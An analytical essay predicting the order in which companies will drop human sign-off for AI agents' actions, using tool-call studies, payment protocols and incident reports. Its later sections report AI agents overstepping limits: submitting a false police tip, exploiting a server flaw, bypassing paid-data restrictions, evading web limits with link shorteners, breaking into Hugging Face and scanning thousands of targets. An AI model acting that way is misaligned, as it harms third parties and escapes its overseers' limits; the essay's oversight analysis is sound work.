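Companies will probably stop requiring human approval for an AI agent's reading and drafting first, and for its irreversible or legally restricted acts last. No single explanation from the seven cases produces this order, but together they suggest that it depends on how much damage one mistake can do, whether anyone can undo it, who bears the loss, how often the action comes up, and whether a law requires human sign-off.

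*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends matching human approval to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing it as agents prove reliable. It also states that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. These recommendations are weak evidence of what companies will do.

### The expected order

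| Step | Actions | Example | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading, searching and drafting | Summarizing a contract | Nothing changes until somebody uses the result |
| 2 | Reversible changes inside the organization's own systems | Correcting a customer's address | Staff can undo a mistake cheaply |
| 3 | Favourable decisions under a money cap | Refunding a $30 order | The company knows the most it can lose |
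| 4 | Routine messages and purchases within set limits | Reordering printer paper | Mistakes reach outsiders and are hard to take back |
| 5 | Adverse decisions that people can appeal | Refusing a refund | Somebody else bears most of the loss, and a law may require a person |
| 6 | Irreversible, uncapped or licensed acts | Deleting a live database | One mistake can do great harm, or the law reserves the act for a professional |

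A step has lost sign-off when most organizations let agents take that kind of action by default, without a person checking each one. The steps will overlap, because a cautious bank may still check its agent's drafts while a small online shop lets its agent pay refunds.

Reading and drafting are likely to lose sign-off first, partly because agents do so much of both that approving each action would take longer than doing the work by hand. But reading a confidential record can harm someone even if the agent does nothing else with it. And someone still has to decide whether to send a draft. An employee who sends forty of the agent's letters a day without reading them is approving them in name only.

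Changes to an organization's own systems come next if staff can reverse them, as developers can with an agent's file edits. But a change gets harder to undo as other work builds on it. If an agent wrongly merges two customers' records, an employee can separate them in minutes that afternoon, but doing so might take days after three months of orders and invoices.

Refunded money rarely comes back, but a cap keeps the loss small, as it does for insurers' automatic payments. In a made-up example, 5% of the refunds a shop's agent grants are mistakes, an employee would catch half of those mistakes, and each check costs $3. Under the cost rule, sign-off is worth having only for refunds above $120. The shop could start by letting the agent grant refunds of up to $50 without sign-off, then raise that cap later. However, customers may learn which false claims the agent accepts. If the error rate rose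 to 20% and employees still caught half of the mistakes, sign-off would be worth having for refunds above $30, so the $50 cap would be too high.

There is no natural limit to the harm a message can do. A wrong meeting reminder wastes half an hour, while a wrong sentence about a delivery date could lose a contract, so companies will probably drop sign-off for messages that follow a template before they drop it for other messages. Purchases are easier to limit, by price and seller, but the agent still has to judge what somebody wants. Even a cheap purchase can be useless if, for example, it is a non-refundable train ticket for the wrong day.

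Adverse decisions are the hardest to place in this order. Lenders and social platforms already automate many of them, since the applicant or user bears most of the loss. Even so, most companies will probably let an agent pay refunds before they let it refuse them, because laws on automated decisions mostly protect people from adverse ones, and because refused customers complain or leave. Allianz, for example, sends likely refusals of food-spoilage claims to employees. Where no such law applies and refused customers are unlikely to complain or leave, refusals that people can appeal could lose sign-off as early as step 3.

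Companies can move some actions in the last group to an earlier step by redesigning them. Keeping deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days makes deletion reversible, and a spending limit caps a payment. Redesign can't remove a licence requirement, though. A government has to change or waive the rule, as Utah did for its staged trial of prescription renewals.

### Where law could change the order

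The law can preserve human sign-off for an action that would otherwise lose it early. In a state that requires a clinician for medical refusals, an insurer's agent can't refuse a $350 blood test as unnecessary on its own, even though the patient can appeal. Florida's failed bill would have required a person for nearly all insurance refusals.

European law mostly doesn't change the order in which actions lose sign-off, because a lender's agent can usually refuse a loan as long as the applicant can then ask for a person to review the decision. A refused $30 refund probably isn't significant enough for those rules to apply. British companies, which now need to meet fewer conditions, may automate serious refusals sooner than their EU competitors.

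A waiver can also let a licensed act lose sign-off sooner. If Utah's trial reaches its later stages, software there could renew prescriptions for blood thinners without human sign-off while many offices still have a person approve an agent's emails.

### Evidence from a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls, each a single action such as running a program or sending a message. They were randomly sampled from the service that businesses use to build products on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude classified 73% of the calls as having some human involvement and 0.8% as irreversible, such as emails to customers.

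These totals are compatible with the predicted order, but they don't test it. About 8,000 of the calls were irreversible. The rate of human involvement among the reversible calls was 72.8% if a person was involved in all 8,000, and 73.6% if nobody was involved in any of them. The first case would support the predicted order and the second would contradict it, but both fit the published totals. A test would need to compare the rates of human involvement in reversible and irreversible actions.

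Involvement is also broader than sign-off, because a person may have given an instruction without approving the action that followed. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes wrongly identified a human in the loop, so 73% is an upper limit.

People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, so simple work did not lose human involvement first. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer, and that experienced users, who grant more independence, may bring the harder tasks. Long tasks may therefore lose sign-off on several kinds of action at once.

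Anthropic also grouped similar calls and had Claude score them from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to act. It published examples with high scores on one or the other:

| Group of actions | Predicted step | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that systems are running | 1 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 4 | 1.7 | 7.6 |
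| Trading cryptocurrency | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 6, unless easily undone | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 1, but confidential | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 6 | 4.8 | 2.9 |

Most rows fit the pattern, with agents sending reminders far more independently than they changed live applications or moved chemicals. The medical records row shows that the sensitivity of data can matter more than whether an action only reads it. But a low autonomy score doesn't mean that anyone approved the action. An agent that fetches a record whenever a nurse asks can score low because it is following instructions, even if the nurse never sees a permission prompt.

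About half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test results easily. The study therefore provides much less evidence about refunds or refusals.

### Users who drop every check at once

Anthropic could follow whole Claude Code sessions, and found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, users turned it on over 40% of the time. Some of that rise may be a selection effect, since people who distrust the tool are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

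Full auto-approval drops sign-off on harmless file edits and irreversible commands at the same time, so these users did not follow the predicted order. The order probably describes the defaults that companies choose better than what individuals do when prompts annoy them. Auto mode later restored an automatic check on the riskier commands, but not human sign-off.

Experienced users did watch more actively, interrupting Claude in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If agents became good at judging when to ask, they could ask about a doubtful $10 purchase but not about a safe $500 one. A fixed order for removing sign-off would then matter less, but the agent would be deciding when to consult a person.

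### Cryptocurrency trades and simulated actions

The cryptocurrency trading agents had one of the highest autonomy scores, even though trading seems to belong in step 6 because a trade is normally irreversible and a bad one can lose a lot of money.

The trades may not have been real. Anthropic couldn't tell whether anybody executed them, and someone testing a strategy with pretend money has no reason to approve each order. If they were real, the cost rule could explain the lack of approval. Prices move while an agent waits, so review is expensive, and traders usually risk their own money, so no customer or regulator insists on a check. The account balance also caps losses if the agent can't borrow or draw on other funds, which puts an agent with $500 closer to step 4 than to step 6.

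A few accounts could still be dangerous even if the average risk score is low. If 99 agents trade with $50 each and one trades with $500,000, nearly all the money is in the least typical account.

The uncertainty about what was real also affects other parts of the study. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest calls were security tests. If so, agents do fewer dangerous things alone than the scores suggest. But anyone who classifies actions from an agent's instructions alone could also mistake real actions for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the open internet.

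### Purchases within limits signed in advance

Payment companies are now writing rules for what an agent may buy without a person's approval. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Existing payment systems are designed for a person to click "buy", according to AP2's documentation, so a shop can't easily tell whether a customer authorized an agent's order.

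The first version of AP2 focused on purchases with the customer present, according to the protocol's roadmap. A later specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also details how a customer can authorize a purchase and then leave. The payments company Worldline gives the example of a customer who wants a pair of limited-edition sneakers on release day for less than €250.

Under version 0.2, the agent writes out the limits, which can include permitted sellers and acceptable items, as the payments firm Eco explains. The customer reads and signs them on a *trusted surface*, a screen that runs ordinary code instead of an AI model. Signing creates an *open mandate*, a digital record that nobody can alter without being detected. The mandate contains the agent's cryptographic key so other agents can't use it, and it should expire as soon as the task allows.

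When the sneakers go on sale, the seller sends a signed checkout with the item and price, and the agent signs a *closed mandate* for that checkout. The seller's software checks the mandate against the customer's limits. The company that provides the payment details runs its own check before releasing them. Both checks must use ordinary code. The mandates and receipts serve as evidence if the customer disputes the purchase.

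The customer has approved a set of limits, and the purchase itself is a fully automated decision. If a fake discount fools the agent, it still can't pay €300, because the price check doesn't rely on an AI model. But it could buy the right sneakers in the wrong size unless the customer had specified a size. The agent also drafts the limits, so a customer who signs without reading them gives it whatever authority it asked for.

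An agent might also try to use one mandate at two shops. The specification forbids presenting a mandate again unless the first attempt failed, but it relies on the agent to comply, even though it also treats the agent as a potential attacker. The company providing the payment details could catch the second attempt if it keeps track of used mandates. Small mandates also add up, so a customer who signs twenty mandates of €250 has authorized €5,000.

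PayPal warns that without a common standard, fraud would increase and it would be unclear who is accountable. AP2 addresses part of this problem by recording what the customer agreed to. AP2 doesn't show how many purchases agents now complete alone.

### What agents may buy, refund and change

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025, using public documents and correspondence with developers. The agents differed widely in when they asked for approval. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked at checkout, while Perplexity's Comet, an AI web browser, proceeded on its own once a user had given it a task. Four of the 30 were browser agents that asked before risky steps such as logins and payments but not before ordinary browsing, which fits the expected order, with browsing losing sign-off before logins and payments.

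Comet doesn't fit this pattern, since it could act on the open web without approval while three command-line agents still asked before editing files or running commands. Other companies may limit this independence. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

Business agents fit the prediction better. HubSpot's Breeze agents work mainly on a company's internal databases and tools. Their actions need approval by default, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run in the background without it. Six of the 30 products could run with no person involved once a company had set them up, and all six were for businesses. Staufer and colleagues did not test any of the agents, so some may behave differently from their documentation.

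*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) further supports the prediction that internal changes will lose sign-off before dealings with outsiders. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that develop agents and survey responses on 86 agents in live or pilot use. Teams said they gave agents to their own employees first, because mistakes mattered less there and staff were around to supervise. Employees were the main users of 52% of the agents, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. Even agents for customers usually assisted human experts, who checked the results.

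In the same survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The data are from April to November 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that this figure is probably out of date. Respondents also came largely from the researchers' own networks.

Companies publish much less about refunds, so step 3 rests mainly on the insurance cases. In its February study, Anthropic found agents sorting customer service requests with considerable independence, but that is weak evidence that companies will let them pay refunds without sign-off.

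Voice agents may get a refund allowance before email agents do, because they have to respond faster. Two thirds of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for approval. A customer who wants $30 back might wait a day for an email, but won't hold on the phone for ten minutes while a supervisor looks at the request.

### When companies took permissions back

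Removing sign-off isn't always permanent. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found did minimal harm.

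In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might know something about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of the tip only in October, when Anthropic told them.

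Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. This is a problem for any plan that relies on agents to ask for help. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company changed its training and cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Fetching a web page is in step 1 and sending a routine form is in step 4, so the reversal affected actions that come fairly early in the predicted order for losing sign-off. Both actions are riskier on the open internet than inside a company's own systems.

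In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that this break-in and Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents suggest the models stayed focused on their assigned tests and had no separate goals. An agent can therefore do serious harm while working on a task someone gave it.

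Companies can respond to such incidents without bringing back human sign-off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who gets involved only after the software has blocked the action. However, people have taken back control of some larger decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed some releases and paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

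All this is weaker evidence about ordinary products, because many of the incidents happened in tests. The models in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents were running without their usual safeguards against hacking.

### Small actions that add up

In one of those incidents, an internal Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application, according to Fortune (2026). The model stopped once it concluded that the system wasn't part of the exercise. Checking whether one public server responds is almost as harmless as reading a web page, and a reviewer who saw a single scan might well have allowed it. But scanning thousands of targets is a search for one to break into. A limit on how many different servers the model could contact would have stopped it much sooner than a rule applied to each scan separately.

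Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. An agent that is allowed to read a company's customer list and send routine emails without approval could leak the list by email. The company could prevent this by requiring approval for any outside message sent after the agent has opened confidential data.

Limits on each agent fail when there are many agents. If each may contact 20 servers, 700 agents can contact 14,000. Somebody has to track the total across all agents, which is often difficult. Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests from its business customers into a single session, so it may see thousands of innocent-looking actions without knowing that they belong to the same job.

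Checking afterwards can take months. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its tests for incidents like these and missed one from January 2026, which it found in August. It then searched roughly 481 million records.

So even actions in the first four steps need limits on their total. A shop could let its agent pay refunds of up to $50 each and $2,000 a day. Once the agent reached the daily limit, a supervisor would have to approve any more. The supervisor would look at the day's refunds together, which would make it much easier to spot forty refunds for the same "missing" parcel. Honest customers would sometimes have to wait, as with insurers' daily limits.

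### What would count against the order

The clearest evidence against this order would be several major companies letting agents make uncapped, irreversible payments by default while still requiring approval for internal edits that staff can easily undo. One product like Comet is an exception, but if most shopping agents behaved the same way before business agents gained control of internal records, the order would be wrong about steps 2 and 4.

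Repeating Anthropic's study without simulated actions could test whether reversibility guides sign-off. If people were no more involved in irreversible actions than in reversible ones, reversibility would not be guiding sign-off. The comparison would have to cover tasks of similar length and complexity, since people are less involved in long, complex tasks for other reasons.

Step 5 is easier to test, because many shops could legally automate both refunds and refusals. If they let agents refuse requests alone but still require a person to approve refunds of the same size, then the order gives too little weight to who bears the loss, and adverse decisions should come before favourable ones.

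Cryptocurrency trading could also provide evidence against this prediction. If records showed that traders commonly give agents large accounts with no loss limit but still approve the agents' routine purchases, that would mean avoiding delay can matter more than how large or permanent a loss could be.

This ranking puts routine messages ahead of licensed acts such as prescription renewals. It would be wrong if many governments followed Utah and software began renewing prescriptions alone before most companies let agents send routine messages without sign-off. A single waiver under which a doctor still checks every renewal would not be enough to disprove it.

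None of these tests works if we count nominal sign-off as real. A company whose employees approve 500 refunds an hour has already automated them, even if its policy requires sign-off. The useful records are therefore those that show how long reviewers take and how many planted errors they catch.
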